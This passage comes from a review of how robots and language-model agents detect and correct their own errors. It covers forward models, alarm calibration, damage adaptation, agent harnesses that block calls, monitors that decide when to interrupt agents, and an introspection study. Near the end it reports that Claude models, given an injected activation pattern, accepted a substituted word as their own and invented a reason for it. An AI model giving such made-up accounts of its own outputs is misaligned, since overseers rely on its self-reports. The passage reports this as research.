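| Larger changes of plan after higher risk scores | 34.1 | 2.6 |
| Memory of earlier images | 36.1 | 2.0 |

Even the 3.9 points are hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. On the same tasks, the full system rewrote a chunk in only 4.8% of runs, which could raise success by at most 4.8 points, even if every one of those runs went from failure to success. Yet success rose by 8.4 points, from 23.1% without any extra replanning to 31.5% with the detector. The size of the detector's contribution therefore needs an independent check.

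### Catching a failure and repairing it

The test with deliberate disturbances also showed that the robot could repair few of the failures it caught in time. Liu and colleagues saved the simulator's state at the first alarm and continued from there in different ways. One version rewrote the actions once, keeping them close to the old ones if the risk score was just above the threshold and allowing bigger changes if it was far above. It rescued 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. Rewriting with the same strength every time rescued 12.8% and spoiled 3.7%.

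When the robot could rewrite its plan more than once, it succeeded in 47.6% of the disturbed runs, compared with 28.6% for the basic policy, which completed every chunk as planned. Computing a rewrite took about 0.3 seconds, during which the robot continued with the old actions. Increasing this delay to one second reduced success to 31.4%, below the 34.0% achieved by ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next regular chunk.

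Liu and colleagues also examined 140 of the failures that remained. A missed or late alarm was the main cause in 31.4%. In another 23.6%, the situation became physically unrecoverable before new actions could begin, and in 14.3% the policy chose or carried out the wrong action even though the alarm was correct. A better threshold would help only with the missed and late alarms, and perhaps with the 5.0% of failures caused by an unnecessary rewrite.

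The detector did somewhat worse on naturally occurring failures, catching 70.4% of 186 in time. In new runs from the same starting points as this sample, the full system raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%, while replanning at fixed intervals raised it to 64.8%. All of these results come from simulation.

### How many alarms are true

When failures are rare, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 tasks and fails at 5% of them. A detector that catches 77.9% of failures will raise about 39 true alarms. It will also raise false alarms on 5% of the 950 successful runs, or about 48, so only about 45% of its alarms will be true.

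The share depends heavily on how often the robot fails:

| Runs that fail | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 25% | 84% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 1% | 14% |

Improving the policy therefore makes each alarm less trustworthy, even if the detector stays the same. A designer can compensate by lowering the false-alarm target to 1%, but calibration then requires at least 99 successful runs, and the detector will miss more failures at the higher threshold.

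Whether 45% is good enough depends on what an alarm does. A false alarm that makes the robot look again wastes a fraction of a second, while one that calls a person may waste several minutes.

### Surprise and failure

A more basic objection is that a comparator detects surprise, and surprise is different from failure. An outcome can be expected or surprising, and it can be good or bad. The cup robot has an example of each combination. The percentages are the shares of natural runs in *CheckVLA* that fall into each group, with a risk score above the threshold counted as surprising:

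| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The cup moves 10 cm, as predicted (57%) | The command is too weak, and the cup moves 7 cm, as predicted (9%) |
| **Surprising** | The command is too weak, but somebody nudges the cup to 10 cm (18%) | The gripper slips, and the cup moves 7 cm instead of 10 cm (16%) |

Runs below the threshold accounted for 35% of the failures, and more than half of the runs above it succeeded. About 24% of all successful runs were above the threshold, far more than the 5% target, which holds only for runs that resemble the calibration runs. These shares are calculated from figures that Liu and colleagues give for a different purpose, comparing the risk score with the policy's own uncertainty. The risk score was trained on examples of failure, so a comparator that measured only surprise would probably separate good runs from bad ones less well.

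Unfamiliar surroundings can make even a good outcome surprising. *EqC* (2026) points out that a capable policy may cope well in a strange scene, where an alarm would only interrupt it. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) includes a small test of this. A robot had to put an object in a bowl, and in half the runs the researchers covered its camera or shook or overturned the bowl. It succeeded in 12 of 25 runs with this interference and 14 of 25 without it, so the interference made little difference, and many of the failures happened when nothing unusual had occurred.

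Training can teach a detector to ignore some harmless surprises. Liu and colleagues made the camera shake, blocked part of its view, changed the background, or moved objects slightly in ways that corrected themselves. Their detector raised unnecessary alarms in 6.5% of these runs, compared with 4.8% of ordinary ones. A version trained without harmless surprises raised unnecessary alarms in 14.8%.

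Expected failures, such as the weak command, are a harder problem, because no threshold can help when the prediction error is zero. Some evidence suggests that robots often overlook their own failures. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated runs of each of two tasks, all of which the robot had reported as successes. In one task 47.6% of the runs had failed, and in the other 31.8%. This does not show that a forward model would have predicted those failures.

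### Predicting whether the task can still succeed

An agent can catch a weak command before its arm moves by comparing the predicted outcome with the goal. Few tasks have a goal as easy to measure as a distance of 10 cm, so the agent usually has to learn the comparison.

In *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that prediction error can stay low while a task fails, because a robot's gripper can close beside an object exactly as the forward model predicted. Their learned verifier estimates whether the policy could still complete the task after the robot carries out part of an action chunk. This estimate determines how many actions the robot executes before looking again.

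For a chunk of 50 actions, a forward model predicts what the policy's internal features will be after the first five actions, the first ten, and so on. A second network turns each prediction into a score q between 0 and 1. This estimates the chance that the latest block of five actions leaves the task achievable, provided that the earlier blocks did. The verifier combines the scores of the first k blocks as

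S(k) = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)^(1/√k)

The exponent reduces the penalty for long sequences, which would otherwise score low just because they multiply many numbers below 1. The robot always executes the first block, and it adds more blocks as long as S stays at or above a threshold, which is 0.9 in the main simulated tests. If every q is 0.95, S is 0.903 after four blocks and 0.892 after five, so the robot executes four blocks, or 20 actions, before querying the policy again.

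The second network learns from whole runs marked only as successes or failures, so nobody has to label the moment when a run went wrong. For a failed run, training lowers the product of all the scores. It favours lowering a few scores a lot over lowering all of them a little, because most of the actions in the run may have been fine.

Kim and colleagues tested the verifier with two robot policies, π0 and π0.5, on a real arm and on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO covers single-arm tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 covers tasks for two arms. They compared the verifier with robots that always executed the same number of actions, and in LIBERO also with other methods that vary the number (success in per cent):

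| Test | Verifier | Best fixed number | Best other adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, three tasks | 74.4 | 41.1 | – |
| LIBERO, π0.5, chunks of 50 | 94.65 | 87.45 | 94.45 |
| LIBERO, π0, chunks of 50 | 94.30 | 93.05 | 94.05 |
| LIBERO, π0.5, chunks of 10 | 98.10 | 97.50 | 98.00 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, all 50 tasks | 58.64 | 55.76 | – |

The tasks on the real arm were placing a cube in a tray, stacking two cubes and pressing a button, with 30 attempts at each. A robot that always executed 30 actions queried the policy about as often as the robot with the verifier but succeeded in only 40.0% of attempts, so more frequent queries alone don't explain the verifier's higher success rate.

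In LIBERO, however, the verifier led the best competing adaptive method by 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points. Each of the verifier's figures there comes from 2,000 runs, so the lead amounts to two to five runs and could easily be chance. The real-arm test did not include the competing adaptive methods, so it is unclear how much of the large gain there comes from estimating whether the task can still succeed and how much comes simply from varying the number of actions.

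The evidence that this approach beats a comparator is also weak. The LIBERO tests include one competing method that replans when predicted and observed features keep diverging. It scored 97.80%, compared with 98.10% for the verifier. The 97.80% figure comes from the competing method's own developers, who may have run the test differently.

There is better evidence that the forward model itself is useful. When Kim and colleagues had the second network score the proposed actions without predicting their outcomes, success in LIBERO with chunks of 50 fell from 94.65% to 84.55%. Predicting general-purpose image features instead of the policy's own features gave 87.00%.

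The verifier's success rate is sensitive to small changes in its threshold. With the same trained networks, success was 94.65% at a threshold of 0.90, but 85.65% at 0.89 and 89.45% at 0.91. Missing the best value by 0.01 would lower success by five to nine percentage points, leaving the verifier worse than the best competing adaptive method. Conformal calibration could set the verifier's false-alarm rate, but it would not find the threshold that gives the most successes.

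A verifier that judges actions in advance also cannot detect a gripper slipping while the robot carries them out. The robot would detect the slip only at its next observation, which in the real-arm test came after 30 actions on average, or about two seconds. A comparator could raise the alarm before then. Both need a forward model that takes the agent's commands as input, so a robot with such a model could run the verifier before each chunk of actions and the comparator during it, with a separate threshold for each.

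## Deciding what an alarm should change

The same prediction error can have several causes, and they call for different responses. If the cup robot predicts that a push will take the cup to the 10 cm mark and the camera then finds it at 7 cm, there are at least five suspects:

| Suspect | Example | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Somebody has knocked the camera | Compare the camera with another sensor | Recalibrate the sensor or give it less weight |
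| State estimate | The cup started 3 cm further back than the robot had estimated | Look again | Correct the estimate |
| Action | The gripper slipped | Compare the command with the gripper's movement | Repeat or change the action |
| Forward model | The cup is full, but the model assumed an empty one | Push again and see whether the error recurs | Switch to another model or retrain this one |
| Outside event | Somebody moved the cup | Wait and see whether the cup keeps moving | Plan again from the new position, or stop and ask |

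The wrong response to an alarm can make the robot's errors worse. If every camera reading is 3 cm too low and the robot retrains its forward model on those readings, the model will learn that pushes fall short. The robot will then push harder, and a cup meant for the 10 cm mark will end up at 13 cm. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that blur and image noise also impaired robots' models of their own shape and their recovery from damage.

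The robot-control system in *Know Your Body* (2026) updates its estimate of the current state as soon as it receives new observations. To avoid hasty retraining, it changes its model of the body only after the change passes validation. For example, when the robot takes a new grip on an object, it discards its estimate of how the object sits in the hand but keeps its model of the fingers.

### Correcting the estimate

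The mildest response is to correct the estimated state and leave everything else alone. A Kalman filter does this at every step, with or without an alarm. Suppose the forward model puts the cup at 10 cm with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 cm), and the camera reads 13 cm. The filter moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction K of the difference between them:

K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + sensor variance)

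The result depends on how noisy the camera is:

| Sensor variance | Gain K | New estimate (cm) | Variance of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 3.2 |

The agent can also use the variances to check whether the mismatch is unusual. If the prediction and the reading have independent errors, the variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances. With the better camera, that sum is 5 cm², which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm, so a difference of 3 cm is ordinary and needs no diagnosis.

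A reading of 20 cm would be about 4.5 standard deviations from the prediction. The filter would still apply the same gain and move the estimate to 18 cm, because its formula assumes that the camera and the forward model have no errors except random noise of a known size. If the camera is broken, that correction is a bad one, so an agent should check the sensor before using a reading this far from the prediction.

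### Using errors to choose between models

A robot with paired forward and inverse models for empty and full cups can respond to a mismatch by switching pairs, which is much faster than retraining. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, trace this idea from "mixture of experts", a 1991 design with several competing networks, to MOSAIC, which gives each pair a "responsibility signal" that sets its share of control and learning. A standard formula is

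responsibility of pair i = exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²)

where eᵢ is the error of pair i and σ sets how sharply the formula favours the best pair.

Suppose the cup moves 7 cm. The empty-cup model predicted 10 cm and the full-cup model 7.5 cm, so their errors are 3 and 0.5 cm. With σ² = 4, the empty-cup pair gets a responsibility of 10% and the full-cup pair 90%. If their inverse models output forces of 2 and 3 newtons, the next push will be 2.9 newtons. The full-cup pair also does most of the learning, so the robot can improve its handling of full cups without forgetting how empty ones behave.

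Responsibilities always add up to 100%, which makes them misleading when every model is wrong. If the cup is glued to the table and does not move, the errors are 10 and 7.5 cm, and the formula gives the full-cup pair more than 99.99% of the responsibility. The robot would then push harder, as it would for a full cup. A designer should also set a limit on the best model's error and have the robot stop or gather more evidence when that error exceeds the limit.

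### Kawato and Cortese's proposal for metacognition

Kawato and Cortese want to extend paired models from movement to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thoughts. They propose that pairs of forward and inverse models exist throughout the cortex, at levels ranging from raw sensation to abstract plans. A network in the prefrontal cortex collects the errors from all of them and computes the responsibility signals. For the pairs that control movement, the error is

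e² = (desired − predicted)² + w × (reward prediction error)²

The reward prediction error is the difference between the rewards the agent expected and received, and w sets the error's weight. For a pair of forward and inverse models, the desired and predicted states may disagree because the pair is irrelevant to the task, the forward model is inaccurate, or the inverse model is unsuitable.

The network also computes the entropy of the responsibility signals, which is low when one pair clearly dominates. Kawato and Cortese suggest that when the entropy is low, a person becomes conscious of what the dominant pair represents. They expect an artificial agent with this design to learn from few examples, because it would select a small relevant part of a large problem.

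The best-supported part is the existence of internal models in the cerebellum. The evidence cited for it includes recordings from monkeys and brain imaging of people learning to use new tools. The evidence cited for metacognition comes mainly from a 2020 brain-imaging experiment. Participants chose between two actions, and the better choice depended on a pattern in their own brain activity that they were not aware of. They learned to choose well within several hundred trials. Those who were better at judging whether their own perceptual decisions were correct also learned better, and higher confidence correlated with smaller reward prediction errors.

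These results fit the proposal, but they are not an independent test of it because they helped inspire it. The experiment also did not measure responsibility signals or their entropy. The link to consciousness and the benefit to AI are both conjecture. In 2021, Kawato and Cortese were still planning to simulate a simplified version.

The proposal can also miss errors. Its movement pairs compare the desired state with the predicted one, and the two can match perfectly while the gripper slips. An unexpectedly low reward or the pairs that interpret sensory input might reveal the slip, but the movement pairs would not. The entropy can also mislead, since it is about 0.33 in the full-cup example but almost zero in the glued-cup example, where both models are badly wrong.

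### Robots that relearn their own bodies

Switching models works only if one of them fits, and damage can leave a robot with a body that none of its models describes. As *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out, a robot cannot observe its own body from the outside the way it observes its surroundings. It has to infer the damage from the results of its movements.

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. After each movement, it generated 15 candidate models of its body that might explain the sensor readings. It then chose the next movement by finding the one for which the candidates' predictions differed most. After 16 movements, it used the best model to work out how to walk. When part of a leg was missing, the robot repeated the process and found a new gait that let it keep moving forward.

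In 30 runs of each method, choosing movements this way identified the body's structure more often than choosing them at random. After the damage, the revised model could change only the sizes of the limbs, which made the task easier because the damage was a shortened limb. But the principle applies to any diagnosis. For example, if a gentle push would move full and empty cups equally far, the robot should try a firmer one.

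Test movements can also worsen the damage. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids them. The robot keeps its normal gait while a motion sensor records how its body moves. The method compares this recording with simulations of likely damage to work out which leg segments are missing.

In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) gave a robot with 12 joints a forward model that predicts its next movement from camera images and motor commands. A separate network estimated the actual movement from the images alone. When the researchers cut the end of one leg in half, the robot veered to the right, and its predicted and estimated movements diverged. The robot then moved at random for about 30 minutes, collecting 7,000 steps of data, and retrained its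 forward model. The prediction error fell, and the robot could walk forward again. The labels for retraining came from the network that estimated movement, so a fault in the camera could have corrupted the new model.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023), a robot arm learned a model of its own shape from a single camera. The researchers then gave the arm a bent link and retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new samples, which brought its predictions closer to the new shape. They measured this recovery by comparing images, which is weak evidence that the arm could work accurately again. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of the same arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The models matched the camera images almost equally well, with a difference of 0.55 decibels, or roughly 14% in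 squared pixel error, but one model's error in predicting the position of the end of the arm was 13.7 times the other's. A comparator that uses only images could therefore accept a body model that is too inaccurate for precise work.

A model may keep making its old predictions even when it is given an image of the damage. *Pre-trained Image Generators for Adaptive Robot Simulation* (2026) tested an image generator that predicts what a robot will look like in a new pose. After the researchers bent the robot's arm by 45 degrees, the generator still drew it straight, even when given a picture of the bent arm. The picture closed only 2% of the gap between the old predictions and the real shape, while further training on recorded movements of the bent robot closed 29%.

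### Faster ways to adapt

An agent can adapt faster if its designers have prepared for many kinds of damage. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) trained a network on intact, cut and burned actuators from a soft robot wrist. They derived 30 models of different damage states from the network, and the system adapted by finding the weighted combination of these models that best fitted new data. For a single actuator, this took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and reduced force-sensing error by 87% on average.

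They also had the wrist guide a robot arm along a curved surface by touch. The undamaged wrist kept contact for 85% of the path. After they burned one actuator and cut another, it lost contact before the end, but with adaptation it again kept contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials. The wrist served only as a sensor in this task. The method needed more than six hours of training data beforehand, and true force measurements or a known weight during adaptation.

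*RoboAda* (2026) describes a method that compares commands instead of outcomes. A model trained on the intact robot estimates which command would normally have produced the observed movement. If the robot repeatedly sends a command of 10 units but moves as an intact robot would at 8, it has probably lost a fifth of its strength in that direction. For each direction of movement, the method weighs three explanations: the body is unchanged, every command is off by a constant factor and offset, or the change also depends on the robot's state, as it would with a heavy load. This keeps the system from treating random noise as damage, while still letting it identify a real change within a few action chunks.

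A robot can also recover from damage without modelling its body. In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) simulated soft robots with a fifth of their actuators stuck and gave each robot nine trial walks to adjust the timing of its working actuators. In 69 of 75 bodies, the adjusted timing improved on the damaged gait even for the worse of two damage patterns. Among the 62 bodies whose performance had suffered in that pattern, the new gaits recovered about two-thirds of the total loss. When Zhang accepted only gaits that strained the body no more than the damaged gait did, 48.7% of the average gain remained.

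Nine trials is a small number, but they produce only a way of walking. A different task would need new trials, whereas a self-model can serve many tasks. Zhang also assumed the robot was damaged, so a real robot would still need an alarm to trigger the search.

### Correcting predictions during a task

Stopping for half an hour of retraining makes sense after a leg breaks, but not when a cup is slightly heavier than expected. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) leaves the forward model's parameters unchanged and corrects its predictions instead. After each action, the system updates a running record of the difference between observed and predicted states, then adds a fraction of that difference to the next prediction.

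If the model always overestimates a push by the same amount, their equations reduce to

next prediction error = (1 − g) × current prediction error

where g is the effective gain. For a model that starts by overestimating by 1 cm, the errors are:

| Gain g | Successive prediction errors (cm) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
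| 2.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4 |

At gains above 1, the corrections overshoot, and above 2 they make the predictions steadily worse. A gain of 1 looks ideal here only because the model's error is constant. With noisy readings, it would copy the noise into the next prediction.

In tests with real robots that started in unfamiliar positions, the correction reduced prediction error by 65.4% when the robot picked up a peach and by 76.4% when it opened a drawer. The success rate rose from 40% to 80% for the peach and from 20% to 70% for the drawer, with 20 attempts per condition. The robots without the correction also had no forward model guiding their actions, so these gains do not come from the correction alone.

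The simulations separate the two effects. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Task | No forward model | Uncorrected forward model | Corrected forward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Tool-Hang | 27 | 22 | 32 |
| Transport | 34 | 46 | 54 |

The correction added 10 points on Tool-Hang, where the uncorrected model had made the robot perform worse, 8 on Transport, and none on Square. A second change, which gave more weight to the features that the robot's actions affect most, added another 4 to 6 points on each task.

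*FBFM* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate predictions and actions together. It feeds newly observed states into the generation process without retraining the model.

### When feedback arrives late

The limits on the gain hold only if each observation arrives before the next correction. With a delay of one step, corrections start to oscillate at a gain of 0.25 instead of 1, and they grow without bound above 1 instead of 2. With a delay of five steps, such as a camera lag of 100 milliseconds on a robot that acts every 20 milliseconds, these limits fall to about 0.07 and 0.28. A gain that worked well in a simulator with little delay could therefore make predictions diverge on a real robot.

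Late readings also make actions overshoot, and how badly depends on the size of each correction. Suppose the cup is 3 cm short of its target and the readings are one step old. If the robot always moves the cup by the full distance in the latest reading, the cup will swing between 3 cm short and 3 cm too far indefinitely.

If the robot moved the cup by half the distance each time, it would overshoot by only 0.75 cm before settling. It could also use its efference copies to subtract any push that the camera has not yet registered, which would remove the overshoot without slowing the correction.

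### When a model learns its own fault

Retraining can also silence the alarm while the fault remains. After the robot with the shortened leg retrained its forward model, the prediction error fell because the model had learned to predict a limp. The robot needed the retrained model to walk, but an engineer looking only at the new error would have had no sign that the leg was broken. Corrections during a task can hide a fault even faster. With a gain of 0.5, three corrections remove seven-eighths of a constant error.

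A designer can avoid this by keeping two forward models, one that adapts and one that stays fixed. If an arm loses 30% of its strength, the adapted model correctly predicts that a push will move the cup 7 cm, and the robot can plan with that. The fixed model still predicts 10 cm, so its 3 cm error still reveals the fault. Wang and colleagues note that the detector in *CheckVLA* uses a fixed model as its reference. The fixed model will also trigger alarms after a deliberate change, such as a new gripper, so somebody has to approve a new reference.

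A model repeatedly trained on its own errors may also forget rare events and absorb the biases of the current policy, as Wang and colleagues warn. If the robot stops using firm pushes after a few spills, for example, its model will receive no new data on those pushes and may gradually predict their effects less accurately. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how much each update corrects the failure that prompted it and how much it worsens performance on a fixed set of test cases.

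The robot can also use the size of the learned correction to decide when to stop and ask for help. An arm that has lost a tenth of its strength can probably finish its task, while one that has lost half may drop what it is carrying, even if its forward model now predicts every movement correctly. A designer can limit how much the robot may compensate without human approval. The robot should also ask for help when no model explains the error, or when the movement that would identify the cause could do damage.

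## Error checking in language-model agents

The same loop describes a language-model agent that edits files or searches for flights, even though the agent has no motors or cameras. Its actions are tool calls, such as a command to run a program or click a button, and its observations are the tools' outputs, which may be text or screenshots.

### The record of calls as an efference copy

Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, write the agent's record at step t as

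(C, x, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where C describes the tools and their rules, x is the task, each a is a call and each o is a reply. The model reads this record before it writes the next call. The record therefore already includes an efference copy, since every call stays in it next to the reply that followed.

The copy is accurate only if it shows what reached the tool. The harness, the software between the model and its tools, may block a call, much as a robot's safety layer may weaken a command. Xu and colleagues built a harness that records each call as executed or blocked, so when nothing happens, the record shows the model whether the call was blocked.

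*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring in such agents as a comparison of actual with predicted outcomes, but the record above usually lacks a prediction. The model may have had some expectation when it wrote the call. Unless it wrote that expectation down before the reply arrived, there is nothing definite to compare the reply with.

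### A file edit with a stated expectation

Suppose an agent has to repair the program that calculates prices for an online shop. Three of the program's 12 tests fail, two on discounts and one on tax. The agent edits the discount formula. Before running the tests again, it writes that both discount tests should now pass and the tax test should still fail.

| Tests that fail after the edit | Goal error | Prediction error | Sensible next step |
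|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 1 test | None | Keep the edit and repair the tax formula |
| Both discount tests and tax | 3 tests | 2 tests | Check whether the tests ran on the edited file |
| None | None | 1 test | Find out why the tax test passed |
| Refunds | 1 test | 2 tests | Look for side effects of the edit |

An agent that looked only at the goal might undo a correct edit in the first case, because a test still fails. In the third case it would report success, although the tax formula has not changed and the tax test may have stopped checking anything. In the last case one test fails, as expected, but it is the wrong one, which is why the prediction should name the tests.

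The agent has to derive its prediction from the edit. If it writes "all tests should now pass", it has only restated its goal, which is like giving a robot's forward model the goal instead of the command. The harness could require a specific prediction with each important call and store it where the agent cannot change it later. This adds a sentence or two per call, which is far less work than simulating several actions before choosing one.

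### Rereading, outside evidence and prior predictions

An agent can also check its work by rereading it, or by comparing it with outside evidence such as a test result. Rereading takes the least effort, but it adds no new information. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review their own answers to reasoning questions. Without outside feedback, the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones, and their accuracy usually fell. Researchers had reported gains in some earlier experiments, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

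That result is now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to check their reasoning as they go. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its R1 model had learned to revisit and revise earlier steps when training rewarded it for correct final answers. Feedback during training teaches such a model to correct itself while it works, without further feedback.

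Outside evidence still helps a lot with judging actions. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, tested whether a monitor could identify errors such as repeated or illegal actions before the agent carried them out. They compared GPT-4o judging without examples, GPT-4o with similar past cases to consult, and a detector that had learned from past runs which sequences of actions tend to go wrong. The table gives their accuracy on actions proposed by GPT-4o-mini (in per cent):

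| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with past cases | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 32.1 | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 45.8 | 52.7 | 67.0 |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 33.3 | 72.2 | 87.8 |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 4.2 | 79.9 | 92.8 |

GPT-4o's score of 4.2% is worse than guessing, so it probably misunderstood the categories. The past cases may have helped partly by showing it how to apply them. Newer models would presumably do better on their own. On TravelPlanner, a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 93.4%, slightly more than the trained detector. When the detector warned agents about a likely error and let them choose another action, their pass ratio improved by 14.69% on average.

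Current models also gain from outside checks, though less. The harness by Xu and colleagues blocks calls that cannot work and warns the agent when it repeats itself or stops making progress. It raised average accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for GPT 5.5, 4.4 for Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the gain may come from the clearer tool descriptions and advice from earlier runs that the harness also gives the model. None of these checks needs a forward model, because they compare calls with fixed rules and replies with earlier replies.

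Predictions matter more when the agent doesn't know the rules of its environment. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, studied agents playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. An agent has to form a belief such as "clicking the green block removes it", act on it and see whether the block disappears. One system wrote its beliefs as a program it could run, and another checked its model by replaying recorded moves. In 119 successful runs, the agents reached 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. This figure covers only successful runs, in which the agents probably corrected most important mistakes, and it does not separate the effect of explicit predictions from that of trial and error.

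### How often agents recover without help

In *When to Intervene*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how agents dealt with their own errors in 1,259 runs. The agents browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation. The team found 1,403 errors, and the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without outside help.

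In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the agent has removed it or found a valid way around it, even if the whole task later fails.

| Model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered | Share recovered |
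|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Live websites | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

GPT-5's low figure is weak evidence of the model's ability to recover from errors, because it worked on different tasks with a different agent design, and its logs had no screenshots to check for evidence of recovery. The comparison between the two Claude models is fairer. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. All four models are well behind current models.

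Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps in the desktop tasks and three on live websites, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents that recognised an error typically did so about one step after making it. The time from recognition to repair varied more, so noticing an error was often easier than repairing it.

After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. Some types of error may also just be easy to fix, in which case an agent that had fixed one would probably fix the next even if it had learned nothing.

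Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors was often not enough, because one uncorrected error can block a task.

### Correction without visible recognition

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, nearly a quarter, Duan and colleagues found no point at which the agent recognised its error. They looked for an explicit acknowledgement, such as "I typed this in the wrong field", or an action clearly aimed at the mistake. They give the example of an agent that has already found that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between the two pages. It eventually ends the loop by selecting the right product, but nothing suggests that it diagnosed the loop as a mistake.

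These cases suggest that an agent doesn't have to monitor itself explicitly to correct itself. A thermostat responds to a cold room without representing the cold as its own mistake, and an agent can likewise escape some errors by looking at the current page and choosing a sensible next step.

Recoveries without visible recognition of the error are weaker evidence against self-monitoring in general. The logs record only what an agent wrote and did, and a model could register an error internally without mentioning it. In the other 553 recoveries, the agent visibly recognized its error. That recognition may have helped, or the agent may have been going to make the repair anyway. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence in which an agent acknowledges its error, then continuing the run from there to see whether it still makes the repair.

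Counting acknowledgements is a poor way to measure error correction because it would miss the 172 silent recoveries and count an admitted mistake as corrected even if the agent then repeated it.

### When to intervene

If a monitor interrupted an agent after every error, about half of the interruptions would be unnecessary. Whether to interrupt depends on the chance p that the agent will recover alone, the time w that help saves if it would not, and the time c that each interruption costs. Interrupting pays when

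(1 − p)w > c

Suppose an interruption takes five minutes of somebody's time, and help saves ten minutes if the agent would not have recovered on its own. In the desktop tasks, the probability p that the agent would recover on its own was about 0.55 at the moment of the error, so interrupting at once would save 4.5 minutes on average, less than the five it takes. Half of the recoveries happened within two steps. If the error is still there after that, p has fallen to 0.38 or less, and the monitor should interrupt because the expected saving is at least 6.2 minutes.

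This reasoning holds only if the error does no harm in the meantime. If the agent is about to send a payment or delete a database by mistake, the monitor should stop it immediately, even if the agent would probably notice the mistake one step later.

A monitor can do better by estimating p separately for each error. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that uses the task, up to five recent steps and records of how agents recovered in the past. Calculating from their figures, it was right about 75% of the time on 238 test errors in desktop tasks, while always predicting recovery would have been right about 61% of the time. It still missed 25% of the errors that needed help with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41% with Kimi K2.5, the lowest and highest rates.

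Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so they do not know whether helping with the errors ReCoF selects would lead to more completed tasks. The help could be wrong, or it could distract an agent that was already repairing the damage.

### Words that a model did not choose

Researchers can also ask a language model whether an output was its own. In the 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They then replaced the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

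A model could conclude that it had not intended to say "bread" by rereading the conversation and judging the word an unlikely answer. To test whether it also consulted its own earlier activity, the researchers recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" and added it to the model's activity at a point before the word appeared. The model then tended to accept the word as intended, and it invented a reason for having thought of bread.

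The researchers repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern after the word did not have a similar effect, so the result does not come simply from the concept of bread being active when the model answers. They also compared the matching pattern with patterns for random concepts, which makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and weaker in many others.

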